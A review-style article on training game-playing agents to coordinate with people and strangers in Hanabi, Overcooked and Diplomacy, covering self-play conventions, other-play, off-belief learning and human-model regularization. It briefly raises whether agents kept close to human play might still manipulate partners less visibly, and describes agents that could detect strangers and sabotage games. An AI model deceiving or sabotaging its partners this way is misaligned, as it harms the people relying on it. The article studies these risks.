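# Human-regularized agents and zero-shot coordination: AI that plays alongside people, and whether imitating people limits manipulation

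## Why agents trained with copies of themselves fail with people

Human-compatible agents are computer programs that learn to act well alongside people, such as by sharing a kitchen with them in a video game, allying with them in a board game, or driving among them. Most research on such agents belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error while other players' choices also affect the result. A basic difficulty is that many tasks have several equally good but incompatible solutions. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right if everyone does the same, but a driver with perfect left-hand habits is dangerous on right-hand roads.

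Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) tested this example in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*. Ten simulated agents moved around a grid, gaining one point for each goal they reached and losing five for running into one another. The researchers trained the agents from scratch 20 times. The agents learned to keep left in some runs and right in others, and they did well together in every run. An agent from a group that kept left scored worse when it was placed in a group that kept right.

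A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Self-play trains an agent by having it play with or against copies of itself. The 20 groups were divided by a convention, which is one of several equally good ways to coordinate and works only if the partners share it. The idea goes back to David Lewis's 1969 book. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) summarizes his definition as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem among alternatives. It sustains itself because nobody gains by abandoning it alone.

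Self-play scores cannot reveal a clash of conventions, because copies of an agent always agree with one another. Researchers test for a clash with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. *ConventionPlay* (2026) presents the results as a matrix, in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the average joint score of policy *i* with policy *j*. High scores on the diagonal and low scores elsewhere usually mean that each run has found its own convention. Even a small task can allow many conventions. In another of Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments, a speaker had to indicate one of three landmarks to a listener with any of 20 symbols. Even if each landmark gets only one symbol of its own, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes, and speakers and listeners from separate runs could not communicate.

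### The guarantee in two-player zero-sum games

Self-play has nonetheless produced programs that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker, and game theory explains why. A best response is the policy that scores highest given how the other players act. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the others. If self-play converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium.

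In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Write u(x, y) for the first player's average score when the players use policies x and y, so that the second player gets −u(x, y), and suppose that policies A and B form an equilibrium. The second player cannot gain by giving up B for something else. But any loss for the first player would be a gain for the second, so no change by the second player can push the first player's score down:

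u(A, y) ≥ u(A, B) for every policy y.

Policy A therefore has a minimum average score against any opponent, including people the agent never met in training. In a balanced game, where neither side starts with an advantage, that minimum is zero, so A does not lose on average. It also doesn't matter which equilibrium a training run finds. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) points out that equilibria in these games are interchangeable, meaning that a player can use a policy from one equilibrium against an opponent who uses another without lowering their own average score.

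The inequality depends on the players having opposed interests, and it fails when they share a score. Suppose two drivers each receive +1 if they keep to the same side and −1 if they do not. "Both left" and "both right" are both equilibria. An agent that has learned to keep left is playing an equilibrium policy, but it gets −1 with every partner who keeps right. More training with its copies cannot help, because it already gets the best possible score with them and the reward favors neither side.

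Human mistakes can help an agent in a competitive game but hurt it in a cooperative one. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with two small game trees in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive tree, the agent plans for a score of 3, and a human error raises its score to 7. In the cooperative tree, it plans for 8 because it expects the human to pick the best branch, and a human error leaves both with 1.

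Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) state in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that in games involving cooperation, self-play alone does not guarantee that an agent will play well with humans, even with infinite computing power and memory. For example, agents that invent a language from scratch will almost certainly not invent English.

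None of this predicts how large the loss will be in a given task. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained driving agents on roughly 63 years of simulated self-play and tested them among cars that replayed recorded human trips. Agents trained without any human driving data had an at-fault collision rate of 2.1 percent. That rate was 0.7 percent for agents that were also penalized for departing from a policy learned from 30 minutes of human driving. Even without the human data, agents completed about 97 percent of their trips. However, the replayed cars cannot react to anything the agent does. The simulator also starts every car at its recorded position and heading, which probably settles much of the convention before the agent makes a choice, and games give agents less help of this kind.

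### Three games

Overcooked is a video game about cooking under time pressure, and Carroll and colleagues built the simplified two-player version that researchers use. Each cook can move in four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of it. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, and rounds in the experiments last 400 steps. The kind of coordination that matters depends on the kitchen layout. In Cramped Room, the cooks mostly have to avoid blocking each other. In Forced Coordination, neither can make a soup alone, so they depend on passing things across. The cooks can't hide anything or speak. The game tests how partners divide work and share space.

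Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards from a 50-card deck with five colors and ranks from 1 to 5. Together they try to build one stack per color in ascending order. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint identifies all the partner's cards of one color or one rank and uses one of eight tokens; discarding a card recovers a token. The players lose one of their three lives when either plays a card that does not fit, and losing all three ends the game with zero points. A perfect game scores 25.

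Hints are too scarce to identify every card, so good players read more into a hint than its literal content. For example, a partner who points out a single red card presumably wants it played. Hanabi therefore tests whether partners interpret the same action the same way. Fukushima and Puphal estimated how much human players rely on such interpretations. For each of 9,017 plays in 425 online games, they computed the probability of failure from the literal hints and the visible cards. The actual failure rate was 26 percentage points lower than this calculation predicts. Their players come from a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so casual players may rely on these conventions less.

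Agents trained by self-play develop their own conventions, which work very well until the partner changes. Carroll and colleagues mention Hanabi agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to indicate that the partner's newest card was playable, a code no human partner would guess. In two-player Hanabi, the best learning agents that Bard and colleagues trained with ordinary self-play methods averaged 20 to 23 points with copies of themselves, while teams of different learning agents scored only slightly above zero.

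Diplomacy is a board game for seven players on a map of Europe with 34 supply centers. Each player starts with three or four centers and one unit for each, and wins by holding 18 centers. On every turn, all players reveal their orders at once. A unit can hold, move, carry an army over water, or support another unit, including a rival's. Support counts only if it matches the other player's order exactly, and a player who gets no support makes little progress. Many games end in a draw, and researchers then usually divide the score in proportion to the square of each player's number of centers, so a player with ten centers gets four times as much as a player with five. Seven equally good players average one seventh of the score each, or 14.3 percent.

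In no-press Diplomacy, the version without messages, players can communicate only through their moves. The full game adds a round of private conversations before each turn. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) stresses that these negotiations are not binding and that players have to build trust in a game that encourages them to trust no one. Diplomacy tests coordination between players who need each other for a while but whose interests conflict in the end. The seven players' scores add up to a constant, but the two-player guarantee does not apply, because any two players can gain together at the expense of a third.

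### DORA

In Diplomacy, a single training method also demonstrates the whole problem. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent called DORA, which learned the game by self-play without human examples. One neural network estimates how good a position is for each player. A turn often allows more than 10²⁰ actions, so a second network proposes plausible ones. At each position, DORA treats the current turn as a small game, with payoffs taken from the first network, and computes an approximate equilibrium among the proposed actions. It plays that equilibrium, and training then moves both networks toward the result. To find good actions that the second network did not propose, DORA also changes the orders of neighboring units in promising actions and adds a variant if it does better.

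The researchers first tried this on a two-player variant, France against Austria, where the zero-sum guarantee applies. DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practice against it as much as they liked beforehand. It averaged 87 percent of the available score, or 78 percent after a correction for luck. The guarantee covers exact equilibria, and DORA's was only approximate. A program trained solely to beat DORA won about 90 percent of its games against DORA, though no human opponent came close to that rate.

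The researchers had no human opponents for the seven-player game, so they used two older programs instead. DipNet imitates recorded human games, and SearchBot adds a one-turn search to a policy learned from such games. In each test, one agent played against six copies of another.

| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's score (equal play: 14.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
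| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Agent that began from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |

Two DORA runs that differed only in the random seed each scored far below an equal share when playing among copies of the other. Since they cannot both be the weaker player, it is much more likely that they had settled on different conventions, for instance about which neighbor attacks and which supports. This counts against explaining the 11 percent as weak play, such as might result if seven-player Diplomacy were too hard for the method.

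The result in the last row supports the same conclusion. The agent there learned by a closely related method, but it started from networks trained on human games and kept using the human-trained network to propose actions during training. In games against six SearchBots, it scored more than three times as much as DORA.

DORA still did better than an equal share among the DipNets, so strong tactics can make up for habits the other players don't share when those players are weak enough. Results against bots that imitate people may not hold against people, but DORA scored a similar 13 percent in a later tournament with human players.

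### Measuring the distance from human play

The natural remedy is to bring human play into the training. The simplest way is behavioral cloning, which trains a policy to predict human actions by raising the probability of whatever the person did in each recorded situation. A clone by itself tends to be a mediocre player. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) note that clones in chess, Go and Diplomacy perform worse than the people they imitate. Starting self-play from a clone helps, but they also report that such agents move away from human play as training continues. Training therefore has to keep the agents close to human play, which requires a measure of how far they have moved.

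The usual measure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which expresses in units called nats how far one probability distribution departs from another. For each action, take the natural logarithm of the agent's probability divided by the human model's probability, then average these logarithms, weighting each by how often the agent takes the action. Suppose that in some situation the human model supports an ally with probability 0.9 and attacks with probability 0.1, while the agent does each half the time. The divergence is

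0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

An agent that always attacked would have a divergence of ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30 nats, and one that always supported would have only 0.11. The divergence grows as the agent relies on actions that people rarely take, and it becomes infinite if the agent ever takes an action to which the human model gives no probability. Methods of the piKL family subtract a multiple of the divergence from the agent's expected score, so the agent departs from human habits only where the gain outweighs the penalty.

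This raises the questions of how to make agents compatible with people and how that compatibility affects manipulation. Agents might be made compatible by a penalty of this kind or by zero-shot coordination, which aims for good play with a partner the agent never met in training, without prior agreement or practice games. Human Diplomacy players bluff and break promises, and an accurate model of their play includes those habits. Keeping an agent close to such a model might limit the manipulative strategies it can use, or might only make them harder for its partners to notice.

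## Zero-shot coordination: playing with strangers without human data

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, based their definition of the problem on the fact that two agents that have never met still face the same game. Suppose several companies make self-driving cars that will meet every day in traffic situations nobody can list beforehand. The companies cannot settle how the cars should act in each situation, but they can all adopt the same training method. Zero-shot coordination, in this strict sense, is the problem of finding a method whose separately trained agents play well together the first time they meet, as measured by cross-play scores.

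Ad hoc teamwork is an older problem than zero-shot coordination and in some ways a harder one. An agent joins a group that already exists, such as a robot joining a soccer team. It can usually learn about its teammates during play, but they may have any habits. In strict zero-shot coordination, the agent's policy is fixed, and it only has to work with partners that were also designed to play with strangers. A method that relies on such partners may fail in a group that wasn't designed to take in newcomers.

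An agent and a human partner don't share a training method. People rely instead on a common background. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both head for the same famous place without having arranged it, and game theorists call such an obvious choice a focal point. Hu and colleagues exclude focal points from their problem by assuming that actions and objects have no labels that both players know. An agent can solve their problem and still miss a choice that any person would find obvious. Overcooked researchers mostly use "zero-shot coordination" for any first meeting with an unfamiliar partner, including a person, so it is easy to mistake success at one problem for success at the other.

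### The lever game and other-play

Hu and colleagues explain their method with a small game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. If both pull the same lever, they get a payment, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1.0 and one pays 0.9. The levers are otherwise identical.

An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine better levers and scores 1.0 with its copy. A second training run also settles on one of the nine, but it matches the first with probability 1/9, so the average cross-play score is 1/9 × 1.0 ≈ 0.11. Two agents that both pulled the odd lever would score 0.9 every time, but self-play never leads to that lever because the other nine score higher with a copy.

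Other-play changes what the agent maximizes. Write J(π¹, π²) for the average score when the two players use policies π¹ and π². Self-play looks for the pair with the highest J(π¹, π²). Let Φ be the set of all relabelings of the game that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, these are the ways of reordering the nine equal levers. Other-play maximizes

E over φ drawn from Φ of J(π¹, φ(π²)),

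the average score with a partner who plays the same policy under a random relabeling φ. Suppose an agent pulls the odd lever with probability p. Its partner does too, since no relabeling moves that lever. However the partner divides the remaining 1 − p among the other nine, random relabeling spreads it evenly over them. The two match on the odd lever with probability p² and on one of the others with probability (1 − p)²/9, so the other-play score is

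0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9.

This curve bends upward, so its highest point is at one end. Its value is 0.11 at p = 0 and 0.9 at p = 1, so other-play picks the odd lever. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that if one designer uses other-play, no other designer can do better with a different method, and that no method they could all share gives a higher score. The proof assumes that the game has no labels.

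In other-play, each player in a training game sees its own randomly relabeled version of the game. Hanabi's rules treat all five colors alike, so the researchers shuffled the colors, which gives 5! = 120 possible relabelings. An agent cannot learn that "red" means "play your newest card" if its partner sees the red cards as blue. The researchers tested 12 agents per method, with different random seeds and network designs. The self-play agents averaged 24.0 points with their training partners and 2.5 in cross-play. Adding other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.3. Training the agents to also predict whether each of their cards is playable raised it to 17.7 without other-play and 22.1 with it.

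Shuffling colors removes only those codes that treat the colors differently. One of the other-play agents used every color hint to mean "play your fifth card", which means the same thing however the colors are shuffled. Other-play also requires designers to know a game's symmetries in advance.

### Other-play with people

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent, in random order and without knowing anything about either. Two people played each shuffled deck, one with each agent, so that good or bad cards affected both agents equally.

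Teams with the other-play agent averaged 15.75 points, against 9.15 for teams with the self-play agent. The standard errors were about 1.2 points, and the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on 3. These averages are higher than they would be under the usual scoring rule, because the researchers let teams keep their points after losing all three lives. That happened in 45 percent of the games with the other-play agent and 85 percent of those with the self-play agent. If those games counted as zero, the averages would be at most 13.75 (0.55 × 25) and 3.75 (0.15 × 25), even with perfect scores in all the others. The other-play agent would very likely still score higher, but it is not yet a good partner, because it loses nearly half its games outright.

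The self-play agent failed with people even though it had done fairly well in cross-play. It averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in random seed, close to what the other-play agents scored with each other.

Players may also care about more than the score. Siu and colleagues (2021) had people play Hanabi with an other-play agent and with a rule-based agent, whose behavior programmers had written by hand. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based partner. At the time, rule-based agents were also close to the best available on points. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that the best average score for a rule-based agent playing with people was 15, while pairs of people on a Hanabi website averaged 17.

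### Off-belief learning

A private code works only if the receiver reads more into an action than the facts it reveals. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) controls how much an agent can read into its partner's actions. The method starts from a fixed policy π₀, usually one that acts at random, and trains a new policy π₁ on the assumption that everyone has followed π₀ up to now and will follow π₁ from now on.

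Their toy game illustrates the effect. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, but Bob does not. Bob can guess, which earns the pair 10 points if he is right and loses them 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess and earn them 0.5. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and earn 1 point.

Self-play agents learn a code for signaling the pet with the light and score 10, but in about half the runs they learn the opposite code, and a pair with mismatched codes scores −10. Under off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as if Alice had set it at random. He therefore learns nothing from it, and since a guess is worth zero on average, he declines to guess, so using the light is worth only 0.5 to Alice. If she removes the barrier, Bob sees the pet regardless of why she removed it. He guesses correctly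 and the pair gets 10 − 5 = 5. Alice therefore removes the barrier in every training run.

Hu and colleagues prove that a given π₀ leads to exactly one π₁. Working backwards from the end of the game shows why. On the last turn, the agent's beliefs about hidden facts come from π₀, which is fixed, so the expected score Q of each action is fixed too. The agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where T is a small constant, so different runs can't break ties differently. This determines the policy on the last turn, which determines the expected scores one turn earlier, and so on back to the start.

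The proof requires that players move one at a time. The lever game meets this requirement if the second player chooses after the first, without seeing the first choice. The second player assumes that the first chose at random, so each of the nine better levers is worth 0.1 and the odd one 0.09. For small T, the second player spreads its choice over the nine, and the first player does best to do the same. Off-belief learning therefore gives a unique but poor answer here, with a score of about 0.11.

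In Hanabi, a neural network is first trained on randomly played games to predict which cards a player holds. During the agent's training, the program repeatedly draws a possible hand from this network, applies the agent's action to that imagined game, simulates the partner's reply with the current policy, and trains the agent on the result. The resulting policy relies only on facts the game reveals, and both color and rank are known for more than 60 percent of the cards it plays. It averages 20.9 points both with itself and in cross-play.

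That policy can then replace π₀. A level 2 agent interprets its partner's past actions as those of a level 1 agent, and each higher level does the same with the level below it. If the partner avoids an action that looks good, the level 2 agent can infer that the partner probably knows a reason not to take it. Repeating the process brings conventions back, but they are the same in every training run.

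### K-level reasoning

K-level reasoning is a similar, older idea from behavioral game theory. Level 0 acts at random, level 1 is a best response to level 0, and each later level is a best response to the one below. Unlike an agent trained with off-belief learning, a k-level agent expects its partner to keep playing at the lower level. In the pet game, a level 1 Alice faces a Bob who guesses cat, guesses dog or declines at random. Even with the barrier gone, his choice is worth only (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.17 points on average, so she ends the game for 1 point. Agents at higher levels go straight to using the light as a code.

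Hu and colleagues had tried k-level reasoning in Hanabi without success while working on other-play. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) found in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that it failed because the levels were trained one after another. A level 5 agent trained this way averaged 22.8 points with the level 4 agent it had trained with, but 17.0 with level 4 agents from other runs, and it lost all its lives in about 20 percent of those games. When the researchers trained all levels at the same time, these scores rose to 23.5 and 23.2, and the agent lost all its lives in under 1 percent of games. In simultaneous training, an agent's partner from the level below keeps changing as the agent learns, so the agent meets more situations and cannot exploit the quirks of a fixed partner. Cui and colleagues improved the results further by adding an agent trained as a best response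 to all the levels.

Both groups also tested their agents with a model trained by behavioral cloning on about 209,000 human games from the website Board Game Arena. In these tests, a team that loses all its lives scores zero.

| Training method | With training partner | Cross-play | With human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
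| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |
| K-level, one level at a time | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| K-level, all levels together | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| The same, with an extra best response | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |

Cui and colleagues report 16.00 rather than 16.76 for level 4 with the clone, so the two papers disagree about which method is best, but the difference is too small to matter much. The other-play row shows that other-play beats level 1 of off-belief learning in cross-play but scores five points less with the clone. Hu and colleagues report that other-play in Hanabi consistently settles on rank hints as the signal to play a card. Its agents share this convention, but they average only 4 points with an agent that uses color hints instead. A training method can therefore achieve high cross-play scores by reliably producing a convention that people do not share.

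A clone may misrepresent the people it imitates, but there is also some evidence from real players. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports a study in which 241 people each played four games with one Hanabi agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they had, and then rated them. Agents based on off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings for teamwork, and people preferred them to rule-based agents. This suggests that the people in Siu and colleagues' study disliked other-play's habits, not learned agents in general. The 2025 study also found that agents that score well with agents trained by other methods are not always the ones people like best.

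### Varied partners in Overcooked

Neither cook in Overcooked has hidden information to signal, so researchers there instead trained the agent with many kinds of partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, call their version Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 agents by self-play, each from a different random seed, so that the agents could settle on different conventions. They saved each agent before training, when it had reached half its final score, and at the end of training. These saved copies, or checkpoints, stand in for beginners, average players and experts. The researchers then froze all 96 and trained a new agent as a best response to the whole collection. The partners no longer learned, so only the new agent had to adapt. It had a memory and could adjust to its partner during a round.

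Including early checkpoints among the training partners mattered most. When paired with a human proxy, agents trained with these checkpoints averaged 10.6 deliveries per round as a team, compared with 4.7 for agents trained only with fully trained partners. With partners that acted at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. Also varying the design of the partners' networks brought no further gain.

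Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute rounds each with a mixture of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored significantly higher than teams with any other agent, and people preferred it as a partner. It got stuck in front of people less often, and it used both cooking pots about equally, as people do, while the other agents favored one. One of the agents it beat had trained with a model of human play, but that model was built from half the data from five games in each kitchen. The result is therefore good evidence that training with varied partners helps, but weaker evidence about what a larger set of human games could do.

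All 96 partners had learned by trying to maximize the game's score, with varying success. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can cause problems in a kitchen where onion soup and tomato soup are both on order. The tomatoes are farther away, so every self-play partner learns to cook onion soup, but some people prefer to use tomatoes. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play ignores this preference and drops onions into a pot that already holds tomatoes, which makes the soup worthless.

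The researchers' remedy is to give the training partners hidden preferences. They list events such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and assign each a random weight. One player in a training pair maximizes the weighted sum of these events while the other maximizes the game's score. After repeating this with many sets of weights, they discard partners that behave alike, add ordinary score-maximizing partners, and train the final agent with this pool of 36. The agent and a scripted partner that only ever put tomatoes in the pot averaged 278 points together. With the same partner, agents from three other partner-diversity methods averaged between 16 and 23.

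Sixty volunteers, divided among five kitchens, played with all four kinds of agent. In free play they preferred the agent with hidden-preference training. When they played for points, it did no better than the others in the two simplest kitchens but clearly better in two more complicated ones. In one of these, teams averaged 383 points with it and at most 324 with the others, mainly because it used a third pot that the others neglected. In the tomato kitchen, it was the only agent that ever correctly added tomatoes to a pot someone had started filling with them. When people chose onions, teams scored almost as many points with it as with Fictitious Co-Play (340 against 344).

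CoMeDi, the method of *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), builds a varied collection of partners by training each new one to score well with itself and badly with those already in the collection. A partner could meet this goal without a new convention by detecting a stranger and sabotaging the game. To prevent this, CoMeDi starts some games in positions that come partly from play with strangers and rewards the pair for finishing well. The partner then can't use an odd position as a cue to sabotage. In an Overcooked user study, CoMeDi was the only agent with which people scored above the 3.25 they averaged with an expert human partner, but the evidence that it beats a human expert is thin (p = 0.045).

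### Conventions or unfamiliar situations?

These gains need not come from a better grasp of conventions. An agent may also fail with a stranger because the stranger leads it into situations it never saw in training. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, separate the two causes with another pet game. Alice sees the pet and presses one of several buttons, each with its own pair of bulbs. An even-numbered bulb lights for one pet and an odd-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob can always tell which pet it is and the players need no convention. Self-play agents still failed in cross-play, because each Bob had seen only the bulbs for his own Alice's favorite button. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random succeeded with everyone.

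Gessler and colleagues ran a similar test in the five original Overcooked kitchens. They trained ten agents by self-play, regularly paired them with each other to record games, and saved every tenth position from those games. Each agent then continued its self-play from saved positions, so it saw the situations that strangers create without ever training with a stranger.

| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
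|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two of the five kitchens had no coordination problem to begin with. In the other three, cross-play scores rose a lot, and Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of game states causes most of the failures and that Overcooked is unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. The Forced Coordination results support this, but 71 points of the original 118-point difference remain in Coordination Ring, and 44 of 104 remain in Counter Circuit. Either the added positions were not varied enough, or some of the failures do come from conflicting conventions.

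This fits with what Strouse and colleagues found about early checkpoints, since a beginner who wanders and leaves dishes in odd places creates situations that a trained partner would not. People still scored higher with the new agents and preferred them, but those results are weaker evidence than they seemed that an agent can adapt to a stranger's conventions.

OvercookedV2 is a new version of the game in which conventions matter more. Each cook sees only part of the kitchen, the recipe changes, and in many layouts only one cook can see it. In one such layout, a cook can press a button that shows the recipe to the other, but doing so loses points. Self-play agents avoid this penalty by inventing signals, such as putting a particular ingredient on the counter. They averaged 154 points with their training partners but −55 in cross-play (scores can be negative because wrong soups lose points).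 Varied starting positions raised the cross-play score to only −17, and other-play raised it to 4. Fictitious Co-Play reached 46 but scored just 64 with itself. In two layouts, the players have to work out a code during the game from whether their deliveries succeed, and no method averaged more than 23 in cross-play there. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small collection of partners for Fictitious Co-Play and did not test off-belief learning, so better scores may be possible. They also did not test any agents with people.

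The original kitchens remain in use. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) still includes all five among its tests.

### People do not share the algorithm

The main objection to this work is that its guarantees don't cover human partners. Other-play is the best method for agents to use if they all use it, and off-belief learning leads everyone who runs it to the same policy, but people use neither. People also depart from optimal play in particular ways, such as preferring tomatoes, while random seeds and relabelings vary an agent's partners only in ways that the game's score doesn't determine.

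Hu and colleagues defended cross-play as an easy first test to run, since an agent that cannot play with another run of its own algorithm is unlikely to play well with a person. Success in cross-play is plausibly necessary for playing well with people, and the plain self-play agents in the table of Hanabi scores fail both with one another and with the human clone. The other-play agents show that it is not sufficient.

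A better reply is that some zero-shot methods already resemble what people do. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which people reason only a few steps about what others think, and fewer when they expect inexperienced partners. With a stranger, people can also fall back on literal information, which is where off-belief learning starts. The high teamwork ratings from 241 players support this. But the match is partial, because off-belief learning doesn't capture two behaviors the researchers point out. People discard cards as predictably as possible, and they adapt to a partner and establish new conventions during a game.

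Giving the training partners hidden preferences addresses the objection about bias more directly. Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy there is some hidden reward that would produce it, so in principle their partners could cover the behavior of every person who does not adapt. In practice, a designer chooses which events the reward can depend on, and the partners will lack any habit that those events cannot express. The weights on the events are also drawn at random, so they do not indicate which preferences are common. Strouse and colleagues concede that where the game's score is a poor guide to how people approach a task, their method may produce poor partners, as may any other method that uses no human data.

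The two approaches can be combined. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a generative model on simulated partners and then adjusts it with a small amount of human play. Human data also matters more when players' interests diverge. Every method here assumes that the partners share a score. Hu and colleagues leave extending off-belief learning to games with conflicting interests, such as Diplomacy, for future work.

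## Models of human play and agents trained to respond to them

Most zero-shot methods prepare an agent to play with people without showing it any human play. A more direct approach is to train a policy on recorded games to imitate people, then train an agent to play well with that policy. Researchers call the imitating policy a human model, or a human proxy when it stands in for people in a test. Carroll and colleagues used one of each in their Overcooked study, and training an agent as a best response to a clone of human play has since become a standard baseline.

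### A human model for Overcooked

The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recorded pairs cooking together for about 1,200 time steps in each of the five kitchens. They discarded games that ended early or had a score that one person could roughly have reached alone (under 220 points in Cramped Room, for example). This left between 12 and 17 games per kitchen.

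They then split each kitchen's games randomly into two halves and trained a behavioral clone on each half. They used one clone as the agent's training partner and kept the other, the human proxy, for testing. Both were small neural networks without memory. The researchers gave them 64 hand-picked features as input, such as the relative position of the nearest onion, so that they could generalize from so few games. The clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so a clone that had spent three steps in the same place took a random action. In Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, most clones paired with themselves scored about as well as average people did. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, they scored much lower.

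During training, the human-aware agent shares a kitchen with a clone that never changes. The clone's actions are therefore part of how the kitchen behaves, and an ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning algorithm can look for the best response. In most kitchens, training with the clone from the start failed. An untrained agent with a competent partner scores points without doing anything, so the agents learned to leave the cooking to the clone. The researchers therefore began with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy with the clone. Training with the clone from the start did work in Forced Coordination, because an idle agent scores nothing there.

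They compared this agent with one trained by ordinary self-play and one trained by population-based training, in which three agents train in all pairings and a modified copy of the best regularly replaces the worst. They also tested the training clone itself as an agent, and a "gold standard" agent trained with the test proxy, the exact partner it would face in the test.

### Scores with the proxy and with people

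The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with themselves, but when paired with the human proxy, they struggled to match even the clone. The human-aware agent did much better with the proxy than either of them and came closer to the gold standard. Some of the drop was unavoidable, because a slow partner limits what any team can score. But the gold standard agent had the same slow partner, so the partner's slowness does not explain the whole drop.

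Sixty other people then played all five kitchens, each paired with one of the three trained agents throughout. The human-aware agent outscored both others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its overall lead was significant (p = 0.01 against self-play, p < 0.01 against the population agent). Teams with this agent also outscored pairs of people in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages. In the other starting position, the agent left most of the hard work to its partner. It did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the clones were poor models of people.

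These results leave out 41 games. In some, the player did nothing or the recording was too short. In many others, people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps because they knew it was an AI and wanted to see where it would fail. With these games included, the lead over self-play falls just short of significance (p = 0.06). People often test a new machine, so the result that includes these games may be fairer.

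The gain was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents. In Cramped Room, for example, these agents always carried a finished soup by the same route, even when someone stood in the way, and people learned to move. The proxy had no memory, so it could not learn to do this. The training clone was also probably more like the proxy than like a real person. Another possible explanation is that the two sets of scores come from slightly different agents, because the researchers improved the training settings after the study with people and reran only the simulations.

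### The planner

The study also included planners, which search ahead for a good sequence of actions instead of learning a policy. One planner computed the best joint plan for both cooks and recomputed it after every step. It scored higher when paired with itself than the self-play agents did with themselves, but its score fell sharply with the proxy, largely because it planned for a partner who never wasted a move. A planner that used the proxy itself as its partner model did much better. When the planner used the training clone as its model instead, the two cooks often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing.

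The two clones were trained with the same method on games from the same pool, so a small error in the model was enough to wipe out the benefit. But the size of the failure is partly an artifact. The researchers made the clones always take their most probable action to keep the search manageable, and when neither cook varies its behavior, a misunderstanding repeats exactly. The planners also ran in only two of the kitchens.

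### How the human-aware agent adapted

Carroll and colleagues offer some speculative observations about why the human-aware agent did better. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot and waited beside it while their human partner filled the bottom one. The human-aware agent used whichever pot suited the situation. In Coordination Ring, where the cooks circle a central counter, the self-play and population agents usually stuck to one direction and kept colliding with their human partner until the person gave way. The human-aware agent kept to the shorter path when carrying a plate to collect a soup, but tended to follow the person's route when carrying onions.

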